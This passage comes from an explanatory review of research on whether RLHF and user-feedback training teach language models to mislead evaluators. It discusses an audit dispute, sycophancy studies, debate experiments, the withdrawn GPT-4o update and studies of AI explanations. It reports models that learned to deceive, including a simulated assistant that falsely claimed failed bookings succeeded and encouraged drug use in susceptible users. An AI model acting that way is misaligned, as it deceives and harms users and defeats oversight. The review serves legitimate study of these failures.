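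Under the narrower definition, a lot also depends on a very small change in accuracy, which fell from about 52% to about 50% with the general reward in the original experiment. If a policy gives the same letter almost every time, that drop may reflect only how often that letter is right in the test questions. The difference between a slight fall in one run and no fall in another is weak evidence about whether either policy had learned to mislead.

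### The reply from the original authors

Chandna and colleagues contacted Wen around late 2024 with their first results and again in June 2025. The two sides didn't agree, so the forum post includes a statement from the original authors, who stand by their claim and defend it on grounds of both intention and realism.

On whether the misbehaviour was intentional, they write that they set out to study what happens when people supervise a model badly. The reward models were flawed by design because they stood in for that supervision. They call the work a study of a "model organism", a model that researchers build to show a problem under controlled conditions. They didn't prompt the models to deceive, fine-tune them on deceptive examples or directly reward deceiving people. They object to calling misbehaviour intentional whenever a reward can be exploited, since that would cover common automatic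 measures of summary quality and reward models fitted to human preferences.

The researchers also argue that the flaws in the rewards differed from the mistakes people made. On questions, the reward model lacked information, but people were misled by selective evidence and persuasive arguments. On code, the reward reflected only the limited time people have to write tests, but people accepted tangled programs that passed the tests they wrote. Because the policy misled people in ways the researchers hadn't built into the reward, they regard the behaviour as unintended. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that others may draw the line elsewhere.

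On realism, they say cutting long inputs is common in popular software for reinforcement learning, including the trlx library they used. They concede that leading AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many other companies can't. They say withholding the passage from the task-specific reward model imitates real supervision, in which people with little time can't check a long article for every answer. Earlier debate research on the same dataset also gave judges less information than the debaters had. They add that it's worth studying how details such as truncation affect the deception of people.

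The case that the misleading behaviour was unintended is stronger than Chandna and colleagues acknowledge in their audit. They argue that the experiment belongs with studies that induced such behaviour on purpose. But if the missing text was a bug, nobody used it to induce anything, and if it was a design choice, the researchers still didn't choose it to make the policy deceptive. Either way, the important question is whether developers who train models on human feedback are likely to create similar conditions.

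The point about realism is weaker. People who judge answers in a hurry miss things, and a reward model that processes every story in full, as in the re-run, is more thorough than they are. But a reward model with no story has less information than any of them. The evaluators in the human study had the passage for three minutes. The judges in the earlier debate study lacked the full story, but they had a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, a second debater to challenge the first. The task-specific reward model was trained on those judges' verdicts but scored answers without either aid.

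The original paper also gives this reason only for the task-specific reward model. The setting that used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons was supposed to be the closest to ordinary practice. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can see their own prompts while they compare outputs, so a reward model trained on those comparisons normally receives the whole prompt. Dropping the passage from its input therefore doesn't imitate a weakness in how those people judge.

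The argument about busy evaluators also doesn't explain why the policy itself was given so little of the input. A company with a small budget might well cut long inputs, but it would be odd to train a model mostly on questions it had no way to answer. Anyone who knew the right answers would easily notice that the model wasn't improving. The more realistic danger is that developers who rely on approval alone would miss this.

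### What the original paper disclosed

Chandna and colleagues are partly wrong to say that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions these features of the set-up. An appendix table in the paper lists the inputs to each stage of training. For the task-specific reward model, it lists the question, the options, and the answer with its argument, so a careful reader could have noticed that the passage was missing.

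The same table lists only the question and the options as input to the policy, although the code also gave the policy the beginning of the passage. A reader couldn't tell whether the table listed the inputs exactly or left out the passage for brevity. The table doesn't mention the 482-token limit either. The main text presents the method as a standard RLHF pipeline and calls the task long-passage question answering, which most people would take to mean that the model received the whole passage. The complaint about disclosure is fair for the truncation but overstated for the reward model's inputs.

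### The run that rewarded correctness

One result in the original paper seems hard to reconcile with the audit. The question-answering policy became more accurate when Wen and colleagues rewarded it only for correctness, but a policy that has seen only a tenth of the passage shouldn't be able to improve by much.

A small improvement would fit, because the policy could learn to answer the minority of questions that the opening of the passage settles and to use weaker hints in others. With 160 questions in that part of the study, chance typically shifts measured accuracy by about four points, so a five-point gain would be hard to distinguish from noise. Accuracy clearly above the rough ceiling of 57% would need another explanation. The policy might have learned from thousands of training questions how the wording of right and wrong options tends to differ, which doesn't require reading the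 passage. GPT-4o might have been too strict in judging which excerpts were sufficient, or the run might have used longer passages.

The audit doesn't discuss this run, so the question remains open. At most, the run shows that the code could reinforce right answers when something in the input pointed to them. It doesn't show that the policy had enough text to answer most questions, so it can't rule out missing information as a cause of the main result.

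### What remains of the result on questions

The audit does not change the human data. The evaluators' false-positive rate still rose by more than 23 points when they judged the arguments they read, though a bug in the training code can change the explanation for that rise.

The audit weakens the inference from these models to RLHF in general. Training gave the policy little reward for finding the right answer and a good deal for arguing well, so an increase in persuasive wrong answers is unsurprising. The experiment shows that optimising arguments against a reward model that can't check them makes wrong answers harder for people to reject, which matters wherever evaluators approve claims they can't check. It doesn't show how large the effect is when the policy and the reward model both have the relevant text.

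The re-run doesn't settle that either, since Chandna and colleagues had no people judge the new model's answers and so measured neither an approval rate nor a false-positive rate. They reason that a policy must exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, which Wen and colleagues also suggest, so without reward hacking humans should not be misled. But a reward can favour both right answers and convincing arguments. A policy trained on it could become more accurate overall while arguing more persuasively for its remaining wrong answers. Accuracy figures would not show this, so people would have to judge the wrong answers to detect it.

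The re-run's gain in accuracy would probably reduce the total number of errors people accept, even if each remaining error had become much more convincing. At the initial accuracy of 49%, evaluators would accept about 24 wrong answers in every 100 answers if they accepted 46.7% of wrong ones, as they did before training in the original study with the general reward. After training, 28 answers in 100 are wrong, and evaluators would accept about 20 of them at the original study's post-training rate of 70.2%. The false-positive rate would have to exceed roughly 85% before people accepted more wrong answers than at the start. For someone who receives a wrong answer, however, the false-positive rate is still the relevant number.

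*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri co-wrote, distinguishes between evidence of what a model does, evidence of the effects of its behaviour, and evidence of the cause. It argues that a claim that a model misleads people typically needs validation with people, and that a claim about a cause needs interventions that test other explanations. By this standard, the original experiment provides strong evidence of effects, because it measured people's judgements, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF was the cause. The re-run intervened on a likely cause but measured only accuracy and reward, so it provides no direct evidence of the effect on people.

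Training with the task-specific reward raised evaluators' errors the most, and nobody has repeated that training with the full text. Chandna and colleagues see no reason why it would avoid the same problems. That inference is reasonable, and the problems may even be worse here, since this reward model lacked the passage during both training and scoring. It is not yet known how much of the effect would disappear with the full text.

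As of early October 2026, there was no known replication of either the original or the revised set-up with human evaluators, and no known further reply from Wen and colleagues. The most useful next experiment would give the policy and the reward model the full story, train the reward model on the verdicts of people who had only a few minutes to read, and then ask new evaluators to judge the answers. This would keep the human weakness that Wen and colleagues wanted to study and restore the text whose absence Chandna and colleagues object to.

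### What remains of the result on code

The audit weakens the code result less than the result for questions. Around two thirds of the problem descriptions fitted within the limit, so the policy usually had the information it needed. Missing text deprived the reward models for questions of information, but it couldn't do the same to the code reward, which came from running programs on tests. Wen and colleagues also obtained more correct programs when they rewarded passing every test, which confirms that the policy could improve.

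Both runs probably had the same limits on input and output length, but the large rise in false positives came only with the reward for passing two easy tests. If the limits were the same, the narrow reward explains the rise better than they do. The limits could still have added to the rise, particularly if they interacted with the easy tests.

The audit does offer a plausible explanation for why the trained programs lost readable structure. Helper functions take up space, and a policy limited to 384 output tokens may leave them out. Measuring the structure of the programs from the run that rewarded every test would help to check this. If those programs were just as tangled, the output limit would be a more likely cause than the two-test reward.

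The earlier reservations about the small number of evaluators and the simulated reward still apply. The audit gives little reason to think that truncation caused the rise in the false-positive rate on code, but no one has yet repeated the training with longer limits to check.

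## Other evidence on answers selected for approval

Wen and colleagues' experiment and the re-run leave open how much ordinary training on approval makes wrong answers harder to reject. None of the other studies discussed here has people judge a model's wrong answers from before and after such training. Each examines which errors evaluators miss, which answers people or reward models choose, or what a model does when researchers select or train it to please a judge. Most date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that companies have since replaced. Work from 2025 and 2026 adds data on raters and preferences.

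### Errors that evaluators miss

Human ratings favour wrong answers when raters miss the errors or don't mind them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors in 900 outputs, most of them written by language models, and another group to score the same outputs for overall quality. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Because the scorers didn't mark errors themselves, they may have overlooked the factual errors or noticed them and not cared much. Either way, a reward model fitted to such scores would penalise factual errors only lightly.

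In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone by giving five models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively. They also told the models how complex the language should be. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers checked 300 of these themselves. The table excludes outputs in which the model refused to answer.

| Instruction on tone | Factual errors found by researchers | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Minimum share of faulty outputs that crowdworkers missed |
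|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 12.5% | 7.1% | 43% |
| None | 20.3% | 4.3% | 79% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 24.6% | 2.2% | 91% |

The last column is an estimate derived from the two error rates, assuming that both describe the same outputs and that crowdworkers never marked a correct output as faulty. If they sometimes did, they missed more of the real errors than the column shows.

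Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative outputs, where the researchers found the most. The direction of this difference is clearer than its size, because the researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 outputs per row, 6 to 14 of them faulty. The researchers also acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The instructions affected more than tone, since the cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Showing people the same false claim in two tones would have been a cleaner test.

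The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little incentive to spend long on it. They earned £0.60 for checking two outputs, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. By comparison, Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes for a single question.

Hosking and colleagues trained no model, so their experiment shows a weakness that training could exploit but not whether training does exploit it. They also compared two released models. At the same quality score, crowdworkers rated Llama 2 13B Chat, trained with RLHF, as more assertive than Command 52B, fine-tuned on preference scores in a different way. The two models differ in many other respects, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

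Programmers who can run code have a better way to check answers than people reading prose. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave twelve programmers up to eight questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. For each question, the programmers rated one answer from a human and one from GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They had 20 minutes in total and could search the web and test the code. They still failed to identify wrong ChatGPT answers 39.34% of the time. Seven of the twelve said that logical, comprehensive and readable explanations had made a wrong answer seem correct.

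That figure is a false-positive rate, but the study has no baseline for it. The programmers never saw the same errors in plainer prose, or answers from a version of the model without feedback training. The study therefore shows that programmers accept some fluent wrong answers, but not how much the fluency or the training contributed.

The programmers preferred the ChatGPT answer to the human one 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the study were wrong, so choosing among them without regard to correctness would produce a wrong one about 62.5% of the time. The programmers preferred a ChatGPT answer only about 20 times, so chance could easily explain the difference, and the result is not good evidence that errors attracted them. On average, they rated the human answers as more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 compared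 with 3.21 for the ChatGPT answers.

More recent figures suggest that checking facts is still hard for ordinary raters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 crowdworkers with web access to fact-check 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6%, and an AI fact-checking system 87.7%. These figures don't include a false-positive rate, but a developer who relied on one such rater per sentence would get about a quarter of the labels wrong.

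### Choosing between a falsehood and a correction

Evaluators who would accept a wrong answer shown alone may reject it when they also see the right one, so choosing between two answers is a separate test.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied such choices in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight difficulty levels by how likely the model Claude 2 was to call each one true. For each misconception, they had a model write a convincing defence and a correction with reasons. They also wrote bare corrections such as "I don't think that's right."

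The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the defence of the misconception above the bare correction 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that the model preferred false answers to true ones, because a curt denial is a poor answer even when it's right. The explained correction, which is a fairer comparison, usually scored higher than the defence, but on the hardest misconceptions the defence scored higher 45% of the time.

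Five crowdworkers compared each defence with the explained correction, giving 1,330 comparisons in all. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Although the paper focuses on sycophancy, this part measures something close to the acceptance of convincing falsehoods, because the crowdworkers were not the users who held the mistaken belief and no answer flattered them by agreeing with them.

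The study's design made the falsehoods hard to reject. The researchers instructed the model to deceive, then used another reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. They describe no such selection for the corrections. They also told the crowdworkers not to check facts elsewhere. But the crowdworkers only had to say which response was better, so someone could have chosen a well-written defence without believing it. The results show what evaluators might do when a model is very persuasive and they can't check its claims. They don't measure how often ordinary training data rewards falsehoods.

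Evidence from ordinary preference data is milder. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of outputs from a public collection of human preferences using 23 features, such as whether an output was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how each feature affected the chance that people preferred an output. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer an output.

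*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) further qualifies the result. It applies a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid to three preference datasets, including Chatbot Arena, the source of Wen and colleagues' general reward model. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. An average across all the comparisons therefore exaggerates how strongly the data favors agreement with errors, because it also counts agreement with users who are right.

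### How optimisation can enlarge a small preference

A small bias in the data could still have a large effect, because optimisation acts on it repeatedly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that many evaluations show where sycophancy appears without identifying what causes it, and offers a theoretical account of how preference optimisation can amplify it. A standard result about RLHF shows how amplification can happen in general.

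RLHF usually rewards high scores while penalising the policy for moving far from its starting point. In the ideal solution, the trained policy produces an output y to a question x with probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here π₀ is the initial policy, r is the reward model's score, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β is larger when the penalty is weaker, so it measures how hard the training optimises. Suppose the user has stated a false belief, and let S be the share of the policy's outputs that agree with it. As β grows, S changes at the rate

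dS/dβ = S(1 − S)(average score when agreeing − average score when not agreeing)

Training therefore makes agreement with the false belief more common whenever agreeing outputs score higher on average for that question, and rarer when they score lower.

Suppose 20% of the initial policy's outputs agree with the user's mistake, and each of these scores half a point higher than every other output. In the comparison formula used to fit reward models, a half-point difference means that people choose the agreeing output only 62% of the time. Yet the share of agreeing outputs rises to 40% at β = 2 and 65% at β = 4. A modest bias can therefore make agreement with mistakes common, provided that the bias applies to questions where the user is wrong. A preference for agreement with correct claims doesn't have this effect unless the reward model fails to distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones.

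The measured effects of optimisation are mixed, which is consistent with this account. Sharma and colleagues found that two kinds of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2: giving kinder feedback on work that the user liked, and repeating a user's mistake about who had written a poem. When they instead used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the highest-scoring answers from a model without that training, repeating the mistake and changing an answer to suit the user's stated belief both became less common. They also found sycophancy before the reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

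Another of their tests used a model instructed to agree convincingly with misconceptions. The Claude 2 reward model picked the best of 4,096 responses to each misconception. Selection made truthful answers more common, but about 75% of the answers selected for the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. The figure was about 25% for an ideal selector that took a truthful answer whenever there was one. The reward model therefore passed over an available truthful answer for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions. Claude 2 judged which answers were truthful, and no people judged the selected ones, so this result shows which answers the reward model favours but doesn't show whether readers would accept them.

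### One adviser or two opponents

Selecting for persuasiveness doesn't always mislead judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories, with two possible answers each, from the dataset that Wen and colleagues used. The judges couldn't read the stories, but the models advising them could. In what the researchers call consultancy, one model argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. In a debate, two models argued for opposite answers. A tool marked which of the models' quotations came from the story.

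The researchers made arguments more persuasive without training new models. They generated several versions of each argument and had GPT-4-Turbo pick the one most likely to convince a judge. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer when each argument was picked from 16 versions.

| Help available to the judge | Human judges | Language models as judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
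| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposing debaters | 88% | 76% |

A single adviser still helped people on average, even though it argued for the wrong answer half the time. At 78% accuracy, judges accepted the adviser's answer 56 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they accepted at most 44% of the wrong answers. Khan and colleagues report that judges struggled most when the adviser was defending the wrong answer. Their most common mistake was failing to get the key quotations from such an adviser, which an opponent in a debate would have a reason to supply.

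Khan and colleagues compared many versions of the models, from weak to strong arguers. Judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. All the judges in these comparisons were language models, and people judged only the best-of-16 arguments. The human results show that debate works better than a single adviser, but they don't show that people accept more wrong answers from a more persuasive single adviser.

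A simple model shows how the same skill can have opposite effects. In the model, each argument has a strength, and a judge accepts a single adviser's answer with probability σ(strength), where σ is the same function as in the reward-model formula. In a debate, the judge picks the right answer with probability σ(strength of right side − strength of wrong side). The numbers below are invented for illustration.

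| Arguers | Strength when right | Strength when wrong | Single adviser: right answers accepted | Single adviser: wrong answers accepted | Single adviser: judge's accuracy | Debate: judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilful | 2 | −1 | 88% | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| More skilful | 4 | 0.5 | 98% | 62% | 68% | 97% |

In the debate, greater skill strengthens both sides, but it strengthens the right side slightly more. With a single adviser, greater skill more than doubled acceptance of wrong answers but left little room for improvement on right ones, where the adviser was already convincing. Judges of a single adviser could protect themselves by becoming more sceptical, but they would have to know how persuasive the adviser had become. If they required an extra 2.25 points of strength before accepting the more skilful adviser's answer, their accuracy would rise from 68% to 85%.

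In Khan and colleagues' tournament between different debaters, the more persuasive models had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer. This matters because debate would lose its advantage if skill helped the wrong side more. The verified quotations probably mattered a great deal, since a true answer usually has more support in the story. The researchers expect that without them, a debater on the wrong side could invent events to support its answer. They also caution that their models had been trained with RLHF and tended towards honesty, so a deliberately deceptive model might behave differently.

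The tournament is relevant to the dispute about Wen and colleagues' reward models, which couldn't read the passages. The model that selected the debaters' arguments couldn't read the stories either, yet selection improved the judges' accuracy. A selector that can't check the facts is therefore less dangerous when an opponent can challenge each argument and the judge can trust the quotations. Wen and colleagues' policy had no opponent and could invent quotations. Most chatbot answers also come without an opponent, so the single adviser is the closer comparison for everyday use.

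### Feedback from users

Companies can also collect approval from the people who use their products, usually by asking for a thumbs up or thumbs down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this feedback is attractive because it is free, tracks satisfaction, and could help a model adapt to each person.

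A developer can select paid evaluators, tell them what to look for, give them reference material and pay them for accuracy. Users choose when to rate answers, apply their own standards and judge answers to their own problems. They may know better than any evaluator whether a suggestion worked. But they may also reward an answer because it pleases them or confirms what they believe, and they often rate it before they can know how the advice turns out. Visitors to Chatbot Arena fall somewhere between paid evaluators and these users.

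Williams and colleagues studied what training on users' feedback might do, using language models to play the users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in rounds until the simulated users' satisfaction stopped rising. In each round, these users rated conversations, and training made well-rated outputs more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all the situations.

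In one set of conversations, the model tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip. The false claim of success is a wrong answer that gets better ratings because the user can't check it, like an invented quotation from a passage the user has no time to read.

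In other conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. Even when the researchers made only 2% of users reward such encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and to respond properly to everyone else. The background text for these users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which probably made them easier to recognise than real users would be. A company that looked only at average behaviour could miss harm confined to so few people. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no increase in either.

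No people took part as users or judges, and the researchers built the weaknesses into the simulated feedback. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such weaknesses where they exist, but not how common they are or how often real users would believe the model's false claims.

The therapy conversations also show why agreeing with a user differs from getting a wrong answer accepted. If a model confirms a user's belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, one of the misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' collection, and the user approves, the user has accepted a wrong answer but hasn't changed their mind. Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged questions about unfamiliar passages, so they had no existing belief for the model to confirm, and it had to persuade them with its argument.

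Much sycophantic agreement, such as praise for a weak poem or support for a rash decision, involves no factual answer, so there may be no way to calculate a false-positive rate. The agreement can still do harm by making people more confident in a bad idea. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites a 2026 finding by Cheng and colleagues that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about personal relationships, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave the behaviour in place. But a rise in sycophancy isn't by itself evidence that a model has become better at getting users to accept errors, since a model could do that while contradicting them, and users could find a flattering model easy to see through.

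### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

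OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback," in a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a later, more specific account, in which OpenAI said that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI still considered the ratings often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong.

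OpenAI's checks before the release also relied partly on approval. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI went ahead because of favourable reactions in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that the company had no tests for excessive friendliness. Approval in the A/B tests could show that users liked the new version, but not that it was pleasing them in ways OpenAI didn't want.

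This evidence comes from a real product with real users, unlike Williams and colleagues' simulation, but it is much less controlled. OpenAI made several training changes at once, and the diagnosis is its own. Its explanation makes it plausible that rewarding users' approval contributed to the sycophancy. These accounts include no figures for how often users believed false statements before and after the update, so they can't show whether the model's wrong answers became harder to reject.

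## Experiments with explanations of a classifier's recommendation

In experiments with explanations, researchers count how often people accept wrong answers, which the published accounts of the GPT-4o update do not report. Many of these experiments used classifiers, which are models that choose from a fixed list of answers, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review. A classifier gives no reasons for its choice, so researchers usually add some afterwards. One common method estimates which words affected the choice most and highlights them for the user.

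In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on three tasks and found that they mostly made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Researchers had hoped that explanations would help people decide when to trust a recommendation. For example, a reader who saw the AI relying on irrelevant words might reject its answer.

### Why the AI must not be much better than its users

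Earlier studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in the recent studies they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than people working either without it or with it. In that case, an explanation can improve decisions just by making people accept the AI's recommendations more often.

A little algebra shows why. Let h be the accuracy of people working alone and a the AI's accuracy. If people follow the AI in a share s of their disagreements with it, with no sense of who is right in each case, their average score is

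accuracy = h + s(a − h)

Accuracy rises with s when the AI is better than the people. If the two are equally good, s makes no difference, so people can improve only by following the AI in the right cases. The table applies the formula to four of the earlier studies, using the figures that Bansal and colleagues collected. The last column, derived from those figures, gives the share of disagreements in which people could have reached the reported score by following the AI at random.

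| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI | Random following that gives the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (first study) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 65% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (second study) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 61% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% |

People probably didn't choose at random, but the gains are not evidence that they could spot the AI's errors. Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. In almost every condition, participants would have done better by always following the AI, and even a perfectly rational user would have gained little by adding human judgement to the AI's.

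### Explanations when people and the AI are equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. Some participants read 50 reviews, either of beers or of books, and judged whether each was mostly positive or mostly negative. People working alone in pilot studies had scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews, and the AI scored 84% on both sets. Other participants answered 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a multiple-choice exam in logical reasoning. People had scored 67% on these questions, and the AI scored 65%.

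One group in each task worked without the AI. The other groups all saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and they differed in what else they saw:

- no explanation;
- an explanation of the recommended answer;
- explanations of both the recommended answer and the AI's second choice;
- an "adaptive" explanation, which covered the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low.

For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words. An extra group saw adaptive explanations in which one researcher had picked the most convincing phrases by hand. No automatic method could explain the LSAT answers well, so the researchers shortened a preparation book's official explanation of each right answer and wrote a supporting argument in the same style for each wrong option. When the AI recommended a wrong option, participants therefore read a human-written argument for it.

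About 100 crowdworkers took part in each group, 1,626 in all. After each review, they learned whether they had been right. They earned five cents for each correct decision, plus a bonus for scoring above 90%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so always following it would not earn the bonus.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Following the AI indiscriminately could have brought them to 84% at most, so they must have had some success in choosing when to follow it. People and the AI together did better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. This occurred on all three tasks and with every kind of assistance, but explanations did not measurably improve the results. With an explanation of the recommended answer, people scored 88% on the beer reviews, which was not significantly different from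 89% (p = 0.24). The differences were also insignificant on the book reviews (p = 0.22) and the LSAT (p = 0.64).

This lack of change hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The reviews had only two possible answers, so people who did worse when the AI was wrong were accepting more of its wrong recommendations. On the LSAT, accuracy is a less exact measure of acceptance, because someone can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

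The AI was right about 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong about 8. If an explanation leads someone to accept one more right recommendation and one more wrong one, their accuracy score stays the same, but their acceptance rate rises by 2.4 percentage points for right recommendations and 12.5 points for wrong ones. The false-positive rate can therefore rise a lot without changing the accuracy score.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation did 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. The paper's abstract says that explanations increased acceptance regardless of correctness, but they did so in only two of the three tasks. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious to most people, who learned from the feedback to rely on the AI less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants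 in this task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT.

The evidence for the split is also based on only a few questions. Everyone in a task saw the same ones, so the results for wrong recommendations come from eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven LSAT questions. Testing a hundred people per group reduces the uncertainty about people, but not about how the results would differ with another set of errors.

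Confidence scores were hard to improve on because they were already informative. When the researchers divided the reviews at the AI's median confidence, the upper half contained 24 right recommendations and one wrong one, and the lower half contained 18 right and seven wrong. Someone who took more care whenever confidence was below about 89% would have taken more care with seven of the eight mistakes. Adaptive explanations encouraged the same caution, and people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy didn't improve.

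People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked adaptive explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group's decisions were no better. In the sample of comments, 42% of those who had seen explanations said they had used them, but only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9% said the highlights helped them skim.

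### Too much trust or trust in the wrong cases

Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations encouraged blind trust. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT results and found that making people trust the AI less would probably help very little.

The way researchers usually talk about reliance can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same experiment. When people using an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet when researchers count the mistakes in such experiments, they often find that most came from accepting wrong recommendations, which the usual definition calls relying on the AI too much.

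To resolve this, Guo and colleagues compare people with three imaginary decision-makers. The first always follows whichever of the AI or the person is more accurate overall. The second sees both answers to every question and follows the one more likely to be right. The third chooses equally well but must follow the AI as often as the real participants did. The gap between the second and the third is the reliance loss described earlier, and the gap between the third and the real participants is the discrimination loss.

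An invented example shows how different these two losses can be. In 40 disagreements, the AI is right 18 times, the person is right 18 times, and both are wrong 4 times. An ideal decision-maker gets 36 right. The participants follow the AI 24 times, which is slightly too often, because any 24 cases must include at least two where the person is right, so the best possible score is 34. They follow the AI in only 12 of the 18 cases where it is right and keep their own answer in only 8 of the 18 cases where they are right, so they score 20. They therefore lose 2 right answers by following the AI too often and 14 by following it in the wrong cases.

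In the LSAT experiment, participants in every group followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, and explanations didn't significantly reduce either kind of loss. A general warning to trust the AI less would have addressed only the small loss. To reduce the larger one, participants needed information that distinguished questions the AI was likely to get right from those it was likely to get wrong.

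This changes the diagnosis, but people still did worse with an explanation when the AI was wrong. The size of the second loss depends on a demanding standard of comparison, because Guo and colleagues' main estimate assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows the experiment's own results, which is more than anyone could know in advance. They also checked their conclusions with a more cautious estimate. Bansal and colleagues showed participants the AI's answer from the start, so each participant's unaided answer has to be inferred.

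### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer another reason why explanations had failed. They argue that people decide whether to solve a task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked by weighing the effort of each option against what they expect to gain. If reading an explanation takes about as much effort as solving the task, it gives people no new reason to check.

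To put the account in numbers, let a be the share of the AI's answers that are right, b the value of a right answer, s the time and effort needed to solve the task, and v the time and effort needed to check the AI's answer using its explanation. Someone who always follows the AI loses b whenever it is wrong, or (1 − a)b on average. Someone who checks spends v every time and another s when the AI is wrong, or v + (1 − a)s on average. The table assumes an AI that is right 80% of the time, and the other values are invented.

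| Situation | Solve alone | Check the explanation | Follow without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, clear explanation (b = 100, s = 5, v = 4) | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Hard task, clear explanation (b = 100, s = 40, v = 8) | 40 | 16 | 20 |
| Hard task, laborious explanation (b = 100, s = 40, v = 30) | 40 | 38 | 20 |
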